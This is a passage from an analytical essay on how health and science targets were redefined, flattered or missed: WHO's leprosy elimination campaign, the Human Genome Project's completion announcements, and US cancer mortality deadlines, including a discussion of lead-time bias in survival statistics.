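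In the text it drafted for the Assembly's 1998 resolution, WHO's *Elimination of leprosy as a public health problem*, the Executive Board had credited progress partly to "intensified case-finding activities". In January 2005 WHO held a meeting of programme managers in Kathmandu that produced nearly the opposite advice. As Lockwood and colleagues summarize its directives, programmes were to:

- stop all active searches for new patients
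- stop examining the households of known patients
- treat new patients only after local authorities had confirmed the diagnosis
- leave patients with a single skin patch off the register
- delete each patient's name on the day of the last dose

Some of this was reasonable bookkeeping. Nsagha and colleagues report that Indian clinics had been making wrong diagnoses and registering old patients as new, so a second check had a purpose. Ending household checks is much harder to justify medically, since people in close contact with a patient run the greatest risk. WHO now recommends screening them.

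New diagnoses in India fell by 75 percent between 2003 and 2005. The Kathmandu directives can explain at most part of this, because Lockwood and colleagues date the start of the decline to 2002, and India had already made voluntary reporting its main method of finding cases in 2004. A real decline in the disease could also explain only part of it. Even at 12 percent a year, the top of Meima and colleagues' range, the number of people falling ill would have dropped by only about 23 percent in two years.

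The government announced on 30 January 2006 that India had eliminated leprosy as a public health problem, according to *Leprosy trends at a tertiary care hospital in Mumbai, India*. Independent surveys in the state of Maharashtra, which Lockwood and colleagues date to 2007, found between 2.96 and 9.52 cases per 10,000 people. In 2009 a national forum of leprosy patients petitioned parliament to investigate the numbers. A government survey of 15 million people in 2010 found 2,177 patients, of whom 11.2 percent already had visible deformities. The weighted rate was about 2.5 new cases per 10,000. The government had still not published the results when Lockwood and colleagues wrote in 2014.

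They compared the survey with the 127,509 new patients that India reported in 2011 and suggested that up to half of the country's cases went unreported. This estimate may be too high, because a one-off survey also finds people who fell ill several years earlier, while the official figure covers a single year. Still, one would expect a large backlog of undiagnosed patients after a programme stops searching for them.

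Lockwood and colleagues add that India had no incentive to find the missing patients. As a rough calculation, if half of the new patients India reported in 2011 took six months of treatment and half took 12, prevalence in its population of about 1.2 billion would have been about 0.8 per 10,000. Finding twice as many patients would have raised prevalence to about 1.6 per 10,000, and India would have lost its elimination status.

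### Brazil

Lockwood and colleagues think Brazil's programme deserved congratulation for finding new patients at a steady rate. Instead, it was under pressure to show progress towards elimination. Its figures for 2004 left out the patients diagnosed from October to December, saying that clinics had not yet registered them. This left 38,423 patients, few enough for Brazil to appear to have reached the target. In June 2005 Brazil restored the missing patients, which raised the total to 51,000, and withdrew its claim to have reached the target.

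The figures are hard to interpret as prevalence, because Brazil had around 185 million people and so needed fewer than 18,500 registered patients to meet the threshold. They look like counts of new patients, one for nine months and the other for the full year, since 38,423 is almost exactly three quarters of 51,000. Either way, omitting the last quarter is especially effective at lowering a year-end count, because nearly everyone diagnosed after September is still taking the drugs on 31 December.

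The omission may have begun as an ordinary delay in paperwork, and Brazil corrected it within months. It still hurt patients, because supplies depend on reported cases and the country ran short of drugs in 2006.

Piet Feenstra, of the Royal Tropical Institute in Amsterdam, told Rinaldi that for many people in the field the number of registered patients "has become the goal in itself", and that they had practically lost sight of the original purpose, reducing the spread of leprosy. This is goal displacement in Merton's sense, although a numerical target and a deadline brought it on much faster than office routine would have.

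### The case for the campaign

Health services found more than 13 million people with leprosy and treated them with multidrug therapy between 1982 and 2002. The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, paid for the drugs in the second half of the 1990s, and the drug company Novartis has donated them since 2000. WHO's expert committee on leprosy later estimated that the therapy had cured 15 million people and prevented disability in two to three million.

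It is difficult to say how much of this the target achieved, because multidrug therapy came nine years before the resolution. But the committee reported in 1997 that the goal led affected countries to give leprosy more priority and political commitment, and even the critics agree. Smith, van Brakel and colleagues (2015) write in *The Missing Millions*, a paper about the patients health services have since failed to find, that the resolution "galvanised extraordinary international support". In the Indian state of Orissa, one week-long campaign in 1998 found 62,804 confirmed cases. If people were also diagnosed sooner, as Meima and colleagues assumed, many will have kept the use of their hands and feet.

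Several of the changes that lowered the count had medical reasons. WHO introduced multidrug therapy because the bacteria were becoming resistant to dapsone, the older drug. The new treatment was also shorter, and patients are more likely to finish a short course. But the evidence for the shorter courses was incomplete. Lockwood and Suneetha cite data from India and Mali in which patients with many bacteria often relapsed even after 24 months of treatment, and in 2005 Rinaldi described the best length of treatment as still controversial. When a change is good for patients and also makes the figures look better, the honest course is to make it and recalculate the old figures on the new basis.

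Awofeso defended the word "elimination" in *The place of leprosy in the control–elimination–eradication spectrum*, a reply to Lockwood and Suneetha. Awofeso took the word to mean reducing a disease to a small and routinely manageable number of cases, and argued that going back to "control" would make no sense after so much progress. But this meaning is close to Dowdle's definition of "control" in an article Awofeso cites. Awofeso also opposed asking the World Health Assembly to state that leprosy had not been eliminated, and thought it more productive to fund research into how the disease spreads.

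In *Reflections on 30 years of the elimination strategy*, Virmond, a former president of the International Leprosy Association, defends the campaign and argues that people in the field should be proud of what they accomplished, but concedes that the therapy did not notably interrupt transmission. The campaign's supporters and critics therefore agree on most of the facts, but disagree about whether it could have raised the same money and treated as many people under a more accurate name.

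### After the announcement

When WHO announced success in May 2001, its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, called it a "victory". UN News' *Key milestone reached in fight against leprosy, UN health agency reports* (2001) described the 1991 goal as cutting the level of leprosy by over 90 percent, without mentioning the threshold or how WHO counted cases. But it named six countries that still had work to do, including India and Brazil.

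Researchers and donors began to leave the field. According to Lockwood and Suneetha, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation decided not to fund leprosy research because it no longer considered the disease an important problem, and laboratories struggled to attract young scientists. The *International Journal of Leprosy*, the field's main journal for 70 years, closed in 2005. By 2014, leprosy charities' funding had been shrinking by 5 percent a year for five years, according to figures their international federation, ILEP, gave to Lockwood and colleagues. They also report that health workers were losing the skill to diagnose leprosy, and that some Brazilian dermatologists stayed away from the programme because they believed the disease was gone.

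Most of this evidence comes from people who worked on leprosy and had their own reasons to regret the cuts. There were also other causes. Many governments were moving leprosy care from specialist clinics into general health services, which brought treatment closer to patients and reduced stigma but left it to less experienced staff. The sequence of events is clearer in Malawi, which met the criterion at the end of 1994. WHO then concentrated its special support on countries that had not met it, and a British charity gradually withdrew its money and staff between 1996 and 2009. *Burden of leprosy in Malawi* reports that the programme became worse at finding and treating patients, and that a later survey found high numbers of cases in some districts.

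Some of the campaign's partners had objected at the time. ILEP, a member of the alliance that WHO helped to form in 1999, criticized the campaign's reliance on prevalence. The alliance expelled ILEP, in 2000 according to Lockwood and Suneetha and at the end of 2001 according to Rinaldi. WHO then invited an independent team to evaluate the alliance. In 2003 the team found that WHO had ignored its partners' concerns, and recommended that it drop the elimination goal and instead control the disease, prevent nerve damage and rehabilitate patients. Lockwood and colleagues similarly argued in 2014 that the right response, once it was clear that leprosy was still spreading in many countries, was to redefine the campaign openly.

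### The present target

WHO has since done much of this. Its strategy for 2006–2010 replaced the elimination target with one based on disability, and its current strategy, for 2021–2030, aims for zero infection and disease, zero disability, and zero stigma and discrimination. The 2001 announcement had presented multidrug therapy as "stopping transmission of the disease". In its January 2026 fact sheet, WHO states that finding and treating patients has not been enough to interrupt transmission, and recommends a preventive dose of rifampicin for their contacts. The fact sheet still records that the world eliminated leprosy as a public health problem in 2000.

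Health services reported 172,717 new patients in 2024, down 5.5 percent from 182,815 the year before, according to ILEP's *Global leprosy (Hansen disease) update 2024*. Of these, 9,397 were children, whose infections must be fairly recent, and 9,157 already had visible deformities or other severe disability, a sign of late diagnosis. Twenty-three priority countries accounted for 96 percent of the new cases, according to Pemmaraju's *Commentary on Global Leprosy Update 2024*. Shortening treatment cannot lower any of these counts, but searching less for patients still can. The old threshold now measures almost nothing, because it would allow more than 800,000 registered patients worldwide, over four times the number diagnosed in a year.

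Under the new test in WHO's *Global leprosy (Hansen disease) update, 2024* (2025), a country must first interrupt transmission, then eliminate the disease itself, and then keep watching for its return. WHO tracks progress within countries as well as nationally, and assesses the quality of the programme alongside the case numbers before it verifies a claim. The change matters most for countries like India, where the national average can be low even though some districts have a great deal of leprosy. India detected 91,783 new patients in 2025–26, and *Leprosy-Free India* (2026), a news agency report on a health ministry workshop, says that five states have nearly half of the country's burden. At the workshop, officials cited the 2005 elimination as an achievement and discussed how to stop the disease from spreading.

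## Declaring a stage complete: the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project was an international effort, mostly by publicly funded laboratories, to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters of human DNA. Unlike the leprosy campaign, it eventually did most of what it had promised. But when its leaders announced success in June 2000, and again in April 2003, part of the sequence was still missing. The first version without gaps, which did not include the Y chromosome, appeared only in 2022.

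### What the project promised

The National Human Genome Research Institute, which helped lead the American side of the project, reported in *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) that when the project began in 1990, Congress was told it would cost about $3 billion and finish by the end of 2005. The project had several goals, including genetic maps and the genomes of simpler organisms. An archive at Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists "determine the complete sequence of DNA bases in the human genome" as one of the main goals.

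In 1996 the major sequencing centres met in Bermuda and agreed on a standard for a finished genome. *Establishing standard definitions for genome sequences* (2009) recounts that the standard required no gaps and at most one error in 10,000 letters. A genome of 3 billion letters could therefore meet it with 300,000 errors.

The scientists never meant to sequence the whole genome. About a tenth of it is heterochromatin, long stretches of highly repetitive DNA that seemed to carry little genetic information. The rest, the euchromatin, holds nearly all the known genes. Mardis, McPherson and colleagues recall in *What is Finished, and Why Does it Matter* that when researchers first discussed the project, nobody planned to sequence the centromeres, the repetitive regions where the two arms of a chromosome meet. Specialists therefore understood from the start that a "complete" genome would leave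 out some regions, but few other people knew this.

### How a draft became a goal

The idea of producing a rough version early came from inside the project. John Sulston directed the Sanger Centre, the project's main British laboratory. In *Megalomania* (2002), a chapter of his memoir, he recalls proposing in December 1994 to cover most of the genome by 2001. He and his American colleague Robert Waterston failed to get the money.

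In May 1998 the American biologist Craig Venter announced that he had private backing to sequence the whole genome in three years. His company became Celera Genomics. In another chapter, *Rivals* (2002), Sulston describes how Venter suggested that the public project leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse instead. The project's leaders feared that Congress would stop paying for work that a company had promised to finish first, and that Celera would then control the data.

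The public laboratories first cut the genome into fragments of about 150,000 letters and worked out where each belonged on the chromosomes. They then broke each fragment into small pieces, read those, and reassembled them by matching the overlaps. Celera skipped the mapping, broke the whole genome into small pieces at once, and relied on computers to reassemble it. This was faster, but about half of human DNA consists of repeated sequences, so a piece could seem to fit in many places.

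Scientists in the public project said that Celera would produce at best a "rough draft" with many holes. By October 1998 their own leaders had promised a "working draft" by the end of 2001, as Smaglik reported in *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*. This draft could have gaps but would cover at least 90 percent of the genome with at least 99 percent accuracy. The same plan moved the deadline for the finished sequence up to 2003. In October 1998 the laboratories had completed about 6 percent of the sequence.

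Four months later the heads of the five largest centres met in Houston, where Francis Collins, the director of the American institute, proposed to produce the draft in little more than a year. Waterston objected that the centres had already finished about 15 percent of the sequence by the old method and could finish about half by the end of 2000 if they kept to it. Sulston supported Collins because, as he writes in *Playing Politics* (2002), biologists could use unfinished sequence and publishing it quickly would prevent the sequence itself from being patented. The official reason for the new date was a successful pilot phase, but Russo's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'* also mentioned private competitors "nipping at its heels".

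| Plan or event | Working draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Plan of 1990 | None set | End of 2005 |
| Plan of October 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| Plan of March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| Announced as complete | 26 June 2000 | 14 April 2003 |

Every change of date was public and made the project's task harder. But the new stage drew effort away from the original criterion. By June 2000 the laboratories had finished 24 percent of the sequence, well behind the pace that Waterston had thought possible. As in the protein races that Hill and Stein studied, competition produced faster results of lower quality, which someone then had to improve. Here the same laboratories improved them, using the extra machines they had bought for the draft.

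### Flattering measures on the way

Celera, meanwhile, was choosing its own measures. In January 2000 it announced that it had data on 90 percent of the genome. Sulston explains where the number came from. Celera had read enough short pieces to cover the genome 1.75 times over. If pieces fall at random and their combined length is c times that of the genome, they touch a share of it equal to about

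1 − e^(−c)

For c = 1.75 this gives 83 percent, close to the 81 percent Celera reported. The public project had released draft sequence for about half the genome, so its data could be expected to fill about half of the remaining 19 percent, bringing the total to 90 percent. Many readers concluded that Celera had done nine times as much as the public project, although Celera's own pieces were too thinly scattered to assemble.

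On 6 April Celera announced that it had finished sequencing a human genome, and spoke of elevenfold coverage. According to Sulston, the elevenfold figure counted the full length of DNA fragments from which the company had read only a few hundred letters at each end. Collins told a conference soon afterwards that, for at least two years, nobody should take at face value any claim to have finished the genome.

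### What existed on 26 June 2000

President Bill Clinton wanted the quarrel to end before that year's presidential election. Over beer and pizza at the house of an Energy Department official, Collins and Venter agreed to make a joint announcement. Sulston says that officials picked 26 June because Clinton and British prime minister Tony Blair were both free that day, and that "nobody was really ready to announce".

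At the press conference in London, the Sanger Centre's Jane Rogers gave three figures, which Walgate reported in *Public or private?*:

- The project had covered 97 percent of the genome. The laboratories had overlapping fragments from that share and knew where they belonged on the chromosomes, but they had not read them all.
- It had sequenced 87 percent, meaning that it had read and assembled those letters in draft form, with gaps. The American announcement that day, the National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000), put this at about 85 percent, with an average accuracy of 99.9 percent, or one error in 1,000 letters.
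- It had finished 24 percent to the standard of one error in 10,000. This included chromosomes 21 and 22.

About three quarters of the genome therefore did not yet pass the Bermuda test. The draft may even have fallen slightly short of its own, easier criterion of 90 percent, depending on what the percentages are shares of. According to the American announcement, the project's methods could not recover heterochromatin, about 10 percent of the genome, so its fragments could hardly have covered 97 percent of the genome. The figures most likely refer to the rest of the genome, the euchromatin. In that case the project had sequenced 85 to 87 percent of its target and a little over three quarters of all human DNA. Sulston thought it unclear whether the project had reached 90 percent.

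A television reporter in London asked why the scientists had not waited until they had finished. Michael Dexter, director of the Wellcome Trust, the charity that funded the British work, replied that "we always said there'd be a draft by 2000", though they had been saying so for only 15 months.

Official descriptions that day were mostly careful. Clinton (2000) said in *Remarks on the Completion of the First Survey of the Human Genome* that an almost error-free final version would follow within three years. Collins said at the briefing afterwards that the sequence was not all finished (White House, 2000). The Associated Press wrote of the "virtual completion of the first rough map" (News On 6, 2000). But Clinton also said that researchers had revealed "nearly all 3 billion letters", a generous description of a draft that lacked more than a tenth of its target.

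### What "finished" meant in April 2003

The second announcement was subtitled "All Goals Achieved". The laboratories had closed nearly all the gaps in the draft and reduced the error rate to about one in 100,000, ten times better than the standard, according to Genome Biology's *Human genome project completed*. The sequence covered 99 percent of the euchromatin, which the National Human Genome Research Institute called the gene-containing regions.

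Fewer than 400 gaps remained in those regions, whereas the Bermuda definition allowed none. The institute now described a sequence as finished if its only gaps were in places that scientists could not reliably read with current technology. The 1998 plan had already accepted gaps that nobody could close, provided the laboratories recorded their size and position. Such an exception can make a criterion very easy to meet, since any project can finish by doing what it is able to do. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Standard Finishing Practices and Annotation of Problem Regions for the Human Genome* (2001) added detailed rules. A laboratory that could not resolve a long repeat had to connect it to unique sequence on both sides, try to measure its length, and label it for users.

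The scorecard attached to the 2003 announcement is harder to defend. It listed the goal as 95 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome, which made the 99 percent achieved look like more than the project had promised. In 1998, the stated goal for 2003 had been the complete human sequence. The institute did not show the two goals together, and it judged whether the project was on time by the original date of 2005. The softer wording was hardly needed, because the project would also have met the 1998 goal, which made an exception for gaps nobody could close.

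The same announcement said that the June 2000 draft had covered 90 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome, with 28 percent of that finished. Both figures are higher than those the institute gave at the time. They probably describe the version the project published in February 2001, after eight more months of work.

### The missing regions

By 2004 the sequence had 341 gaps, which together made up about 7 percent of the genome. The 33 gaps in heterochromatin contained about 198 million letters, and the other 308 contained about 28 million.

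The sequencing machines of the time read at most about 1,000 letters at a time. A centromere consists largely of a repeated unit of 171 letters, so one reading held fewer than six copies and looked much like a reading from anywhere else in the same region. Software that assembled readings by their overlaps could not determine where such a reading belonged or how many copies the region contained. The laboratories also grew their fragments of human DNA inside bacteria, and some repetitive regions were too unstable to copy this way.

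Machines that could read many thousands of letters at a time eventually solved the problem. In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, named after the caps at the ends of a chromosome, published a gapless sequence of about 3.05 billion letters. It added nearly 200 million letters to the existing reference, including 99 genes that probably code for proteins. The cells it used had two almost identical copies of each chromosome, which made assembly easier, but no Y chromosome. The consortium completed a Y from another person in 2023, adding more than 30 million letters. In 2025 another team published nearly complete genomes from 65 people, with more than a third of the chromosomes assembled end to end.

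By the literal promise to sequence every letter, the project was about 18 years late. Its leaders judged in 2003 that the missing regions contained very few genes, and that has held up fairly well, since the 99 genes found there are about half a percent of the human total.

### Whether this was quiet redefinition

Sulston makes the most direct accusation, although he was on the platform himself. *In the Open* (2002) calls the June 2000 event dishonest insofar as both sides "had had to modify their definitions" to say that the draft was complete. He writes of the day itself that they were "just a bunch of phonies", trapped by Washington politics. He thought they had copied Celera's habit of talking up a result and watching reporters announce that it was all done.

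The evidence supports a milder charge against the public project. Its leaders had announced the draft as a separate stage in 1998, published its definition, and explained on the day of the ceremony what was missing. They said little about the draft's shortfall from 90 percent, which was an uncertain few percentage points. Seven weeks before the ceremony, the Sanger Institute's *Public Consortium Launches Final Phase of Human Genome Sequencing* had described the finishing phase and given 2003 as its target. The project did not lose money and staff as leprosy work did, and the finished share rose from about a quarter to 99 percent in less than three years.

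The laboratories had good reasons to release the draft early. Collins said that finding the gene for cystic fibrosis had taken about ten years and perhaps 100 investigators, and that one young researcher could now do it in a couple of weeks. Geneticists had already used the draft to find dozens of disease genes. It was less useful for identifying single-letter mutations in a patient, because an apparent mutation might be an error in the draft. These reasons justified publishing unfinished work, but they did not justify celebrating it as though it were complete. The laboratories had been putting their data online every 24 hours, so users gained little from the ceremony.

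The 2003 announcement had a longer-lasting effect on what people believed. *The Human Genome Was Never Completely Sequenced*, a 2017 *Scientific American* article, quotes a 2003 *New York Times* headline saying that the genome was complete. The National Institutes of Health answered "yes" to the question of whether scientists had completely sequenced it, but added that it was as complete as it could be. Eric Lander, whose laboratory sequenced more of the genome than any other in the public project, told the article's author that "the 'finished' sequence isn't finished" and that he always called the word "a term of art". Venter agreed that the genome "was never fully sequenced", although his own company had announced in April 2000 that it had completed one.

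The article also reports that there had been little motivation to map the missing regions, and Lander doubted that they would matter much for disease. This lack of motivation resembles the loss of interest that followed the leprosy announcement. But the technical obstacle was real, and Collins said in 2003 that his institute had been funding attempts to overcome it for several years.

### The medical promises

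Reading the genome was a means to better medicine, and the speakers at the White House in 2000 made promises about that too. Clinton said that genome science would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most or all human diseases. Collins predicted that within 10 years people would be able to learn which common illnesses their genes put them at greater risk of, and that in perhaps another 15 or 20 there would be "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine". Venter was more cautious and warned that the diseases people cared about most could take longer.

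By 2010 companies were selling genetic risk tests, so Collins's first prediction had come true in a narrow sense, but the tests were often of little use. American researchers who had followed about 19,000 women for 12 years reported that a score based on 101 genetic variants did not improve on ordinary risk factors for predicting heart disease. Collins wrote that year that the effects on clinical medicine had so far been modest, and Venter told a German magazine that the medical benefits were close to zero.

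Treatments came later, and for some diseases more than others. In 2002 Sanger researchers found that many melanomas, a dangerous form of skin cancer, carry mutations in a gene called BRAF, and in 2011 American regulators approved a drug that targets these mutations. By 2020 doctors had similar drugs for several other cancers, but they still treated most people with diabetes or heart disease without looking at their genes. Whether this amounts to a complete transformation is a matter of opinion, because nobody in 2000 had said how to measure one. Clinton was even vaguer in his best-known prediction, saying it was conceivable that "our children's children" would know cancer only as a constellation of stars.

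## Goals too vague to score and measures that flatter: cancer deadlines since 1971

Clinton's prediction about cancer had no date, so nobody can say it failed. Other American leaders have set dates, and four of their deadlines have passed unmet. The cancer death rate has still fallen by about a third since 1991.

| Who set the goal | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, 1970 | A cure by 1976 | No cure |
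| National Cancer Institute, by 1984 | Halve the death rate by 2000 | A fall of a few percent |
| American Cancer Society, 1996 | Halve the death rate between 1990 and 2015 | A fall of 26 percent |
| National Cancer Institute, 2003 | Eliminate suffering and death due to cancer by 2015 | Cancer still kills about 600,000 Americans a year |
| President Joe Biden, 2022 | Cut the death rate by at least half in 25 years | A fall of 1.5 percent from 2022 to 2023 |

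### A cure by 1976 and half the deaths by 2000

Mary Lasker, who regretted the March of Dimes' choice of a new cause, also lobbied for cancer research and published a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "Mr. Nixon: You Can Cure Cancer". In a talk posted by Attia (2013), a doctor recalls that after the moon landing no scientific goal seemed out of reach. In 1970 Congress passed resolutions calling for a cure by 1976, the country's bicentennial, to build support for what became the National Cancer Act of 1971. The science historian Robert Cook-Deegan said in The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003) that this promise "was not really sincere". He thought it had done little good, and little harm beyond some damage to the field's credibility.

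The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency that leads American cancer research, chose a more measurable goal. By January 1984 it had committed to halving cancer mortality by 2000, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Committed To 50 Percent Mortality Reduction By 2000*. But the institute's later report on its objectives, excerpted in The Cancer Letter, defined the goal as halving the *projected* death rate. If forecasters expected the rate to rise from 200 to 220, the target would be 110, not 100. Peter Greenwald, who ran the institute's prevention division, left out the projection when describing the goal in *National Cancer Institute Strategies in Cancer Prevention*. The institute's report also assumed that the country would make full use of existing knowledge about prevention and screening. This gave the institute a ready explanation if it missed the goal, since it could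 not make people stop smoking.

The Cancer Letter's *Progress Toward Year 2000 Goal Slow, But NCAB Says It's Too Early* (1990) reported that progress was slow in January 1990, but that the institute's advisers thought it too early to judge because the data ran only to 1987. Greenwald's division later began to consider whether to modify the goals, as The Cancer Letter's *DCPC Begins Reassessment Of Year 2000 Goals* reported. After critics complained that the institute made too many promises, it stopped mentioning the goal well before 2000. An organization that stops mentioning a goal does not have to admit failure or defend a new criterion.

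The cancer death rate was 200.8 per 100,000 people in 1999, according to the Department of Health and Human Services. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) dates the peak to 1991, and its figures imply that the rate had fallen only about 6 percent from that peak by 1999.

The government did meet another cancer target for 2000. Under Healthy People 2000, a set of national health targets, the institute was the lead agency for reducing cancer deaths to 130 per 100,000, a rate the country reached in 1995. This figure looks much lower than 200 because statisticians then adjusted death rates to the younger population of 1940. The target was also modest. For Black Americans, it meant a reduction from 182 to 175, or about 4 percent.

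### The pledge to end death from cancer by 2015

Andrew von Eschenbach, a cancer surgeon, became the institute's director in 2002. His two predecessors had set no deadlines for curing cancer. On 11 February 2003, in a talk to the institute's advisory board, he announced that the institute would "eliminate the suffering and death due to cancer" by 2015. He compared this goal to putting a man on the moon. The board did not discuss it that day.

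Von Eschenbach stressed that he had not promised to eliminate cancer itself. That May, in an interview titled *2015*, he told the institute's own Miller (2003) that doctors would eliminate many cancers and control the rest, so that people would live with them as they do with diabetes. But he ended by describing the goal's purpose as "reducing the burden of cancer", a much weaker aim. Taken literally, the pledge required that nobody die of cancer in 2015, whereas a promise to reduce the burden could hardly fail, because the death rate was already falling by 1.5 percent a year.

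He based his case for the literal version on exponential growth. A penny that doubles every day is worth little after two weeks but more than $5 million on day 30. He told the board in June that cancer research was "somewhere around day 20", when the penny is worth $5,243, about a thousandth of its final value. As evidence, he said the number of published cancer papers had risen from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million. More papers need not mean fewer deaths, and at that rate the number would double only about every nine years, making it about two and a half times as large by 2015.

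The comparison also made the pledge hard to test before the deadline. If nearly all the progress comes at the end, slow progress in the middle is not evidence of failure. Von Eschenbach expected only incremental gains until 2007 or 2010.

Larry Norton, a breast cancer specialist on the board, made a better case by pointing out that several cancers, including childhood leukaemia and testicular cancer, had quickly gone from certainly fatal to usually curable, largely because of new drugs. Those cases show that sudden progress against one cancer is possible, but the pledge required it against all cancers within 12 years.

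Another board member, the surgeon Susan Love, asked how the institute would know in 2015 that it had succeeded. Von Eschenbach answered that the measures still had to be developed, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003). He expected mortality to fall and survival to lengthen at first, and deaths eventually to reach "baseline of zero". Zero deaths is a usable test, though he did not commit to applying it in 2015. He offered no scale or starting figure for suffering, and said only that doctors' ability to manage the burden of the disease was measurable. He described the institute's approach as "we get ready, we fire, and we steer", with a planning process but no written plan.

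### From 2015 to 2010, and then to silence

In April 2005 Senator Arlen Specter asked what it would take to reach the 2015 goal by 2010. *Alliteration And Prayer Were His Tools For Making Progress Possible For People* (Goldberg, 2006) reproduces a later hearing, at which von Eschenbach said that two out of three people with cancer could expect to be survivors. Specter asked whether that would be all three by 2015, and he replied, "Yes, sir." He put the cost of speeding up at about $600 million a year. Asked whether that would bring the date forward to 2010, he said it would "accelerate the pace of progress and close that gap, in my opinion".

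His written answer was more cautious and put the cost higher. In *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach*, he asked for an extra $4.2 billion over five years (about $840 million a year) and conceded that the goal "may not be fully achievable by 2010". Specter had a date and a cost to discuss, but the institute had not decided how to measure success.

By November 2005 scientists and patient advocates were objecting openly. The Cancer Letter's *Scientists, advocates voice objections to von Eschenbach's conflicts, 2015* (2005) reported that the directors of the country's cancer centres planned their own blueprint, which one of them said would be "honest". In January 2006 Paul Nurse, a Nobel laureate and the president of Rockefeller University, wrote in the journal *Cell* that the pledge "cannot be justified even as a statement of aspiration". He argued that scientists would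 certainly fail to deliver it and then lose the trust of politicians and the public.

The institute published a written plan after all in March 2006. Goldberg and Goldberg (2006) reported in *As Von Eschenbach Prepares For New Assignment, 2015 Goal Faces Uncertainty* that it listed 50 steps, including to "gain a full understanding of genetic susceptibility and cancer causation", but gave no programme details or recommended funding. The pledge was too vague to score, but it had already affected spending. For two years von Eschenbach had ordered the institute's divisions to give up 5 percent of their funding to pay for work that he thought would serve the 2015 goal.

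That month President George W. Bush nominated von Eschenbach to run the Food and Drug Administration. In a farewell message, the National Cancer Institute's *Progress and Opportunity*, von Eschenbach still called the goal "within our grasp", but added that "we are defined not by goals, but by accomplishments". A dated goal is meant to fix in advance which accomplishments will count, so that a programme cannot choose them afterwards. By May he had stopped mentioning the goal in his speeches as acting head of the agency, and officials at the institute were increasingly reluctant to bring it up. He still defended it that year in a journal article, *Progress With a Purpose*. Harold Varmus, a later director of the institute, said the claim had not been based on reality, according to Big Think.

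In a 2016 interview with MedPage Today, reposted as *Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure* (2016), von Eschenbach called the statement the biggest mistake of his life. He still believed in the idea, but said of how he had presented it, "I screwed it up." He said he had meant "control" and had never used the word "cure".

He had drawn this distinction in 2003, but Nurse had objected to the promise to eliminate suffering and death, not to a promise of a cure. Clearer wording would not have answered that objection, because controlling every cancer so well that nobody dies of it might be no easier than curing every cancer.

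### A goal that could fail

The American Cancer Society, a charity, had chosen the same deadline in 1996, when its board challenged the country to halve the cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015. This goal had a measure, a starting year and a target reduction, so anyone with the national statistics could score it.

In May 2016 the American Cancer Society (2016) reported that the death rate had fallen by 26 percent and that the goal was "only one-half achieved". It estimated the 2015 rate from the trend up to 2014. Its researchers also broke the result down by type of cancer:

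| Cancer | Fall in men's death rate | Fall in women's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 45% | 8% |
| Colorectal | 47% | 44% |
| Prostate | 53% | – |
| Breast | – | 39% |
| All others | 13% | 17% |

The miss was therefore informative. Death rates fell most for cancers that doctors already knew how to prevent, find early or treat, and much less for the rest. The charity described the result as a glass half full, but it gave the original target beside it. The American Cancer Society's *Progress Report* (2016) also marked a separate target for lung cancer deaths "unlikely to meet goal".

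When the American Cancer Society later set goals for 2035, it again reported that it had missed its previous goal. To decide what was possible, its researchers compared the cancer death rate of the whole population, which had been falling by 1.5 percent a year, with that of college-educated Americans, which had been falling by 2.6 percent a year. Over 20 years, those declines would lower the death rates by 26 and 41 percent, respectively.

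This is close to a model of how to revise a goal openly, but honesty was also easier for the charity than for the institute. The charity had said from the start that no single organization could reach the goal, so it could report a national failure without admitting one of its own.

### Why survival can rise when deaths do not fall

Specter and von Eschenbach's "two out of three" was a survival figure. Five-year survival is the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, usually adjusted for deaths from other causes. Mortality is the number of people in the whole population who die of cancer each year, usually per 100,000 and adjusted for age. Even if five-year survival reached 100 percent, patients could still die of cancer after the fifth year.

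Suppose a patient dies of cancer at 70. If doctors diagnose the disease at 67, the patient survives for three years. If they diagnose it at 64 and treatment makes no difference, the patient survives for six years but still dies at 70. Diagnosing a hundred such patients at 64 instead of 67 would raise their five-year survival rate from zero to 100 percent without any of them living longer. This effect is called lead-time bias, and it arises because survival is measured from diagnosis.

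Screening can also find tumours that would never have caused harm, which is called overdiagnosis. Suppose 100 people have a dangerous cancer and 40 of them survive for five years. If a new scan finds harmless tumours in another 100 people, all of whom live, the five-year survival rate rises from 40 to 70 percent, although 60 people still die.

Prostate cancer shows how large these effects can be. Blood tests for the disease spread rapidly in the early 1990s. Five-year survival rose from 68 percent for men diagnosed in the mid-1970s to 97 percent for those diagnosed in the mid-1990s, according to Siegel and colleagues. Yet their trend figures imply that the death rate was about 15 percent higher in 1996 than in 1975. It then fell by about 3.5 percent a year until 2012. Men eventually benefited, but the jump in survival greatly exaggerated the early progress.

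Pancreatic cancer survival rose from 4 to 13 percent between the mid-1990s and 2015–2021, while the death rate also rose slightly. Survival rose partly because scans now find more tumours of an uncommon type with 72 percent survival, compared with 8 percent for the usual type.

Mortality has weaknesses too. It combines changes in how many people get cancer with changes in how well doctors treat it, and it can take decades to reflect a fall in smoking. Survival is more useful to a patient who already has the disease, and some of its gains are real. For chronic myeloid leukaemia, it rose from 22 to 70 percent after researchers developed drugs that block the cancer's growth signals. For lung cancer that has already spread, it rose from 2 to 10 percent, which early detection cannot easily explain. In a randomized trial, lead time is not a problem because researchers measure survival from the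 same point for both groups.

Siegel and colleagues consider mortality a better indicator than survival for judging a national programme, because screening distorts it less. But in its press release for their article, the American Cancer Society (2026) highlighted that five-year survival had reached 70 percent for the first time. The figure is accurate, but earlier diagnosis can improve five-year survival more easily than it can improve other measures.

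### The dispute over progress

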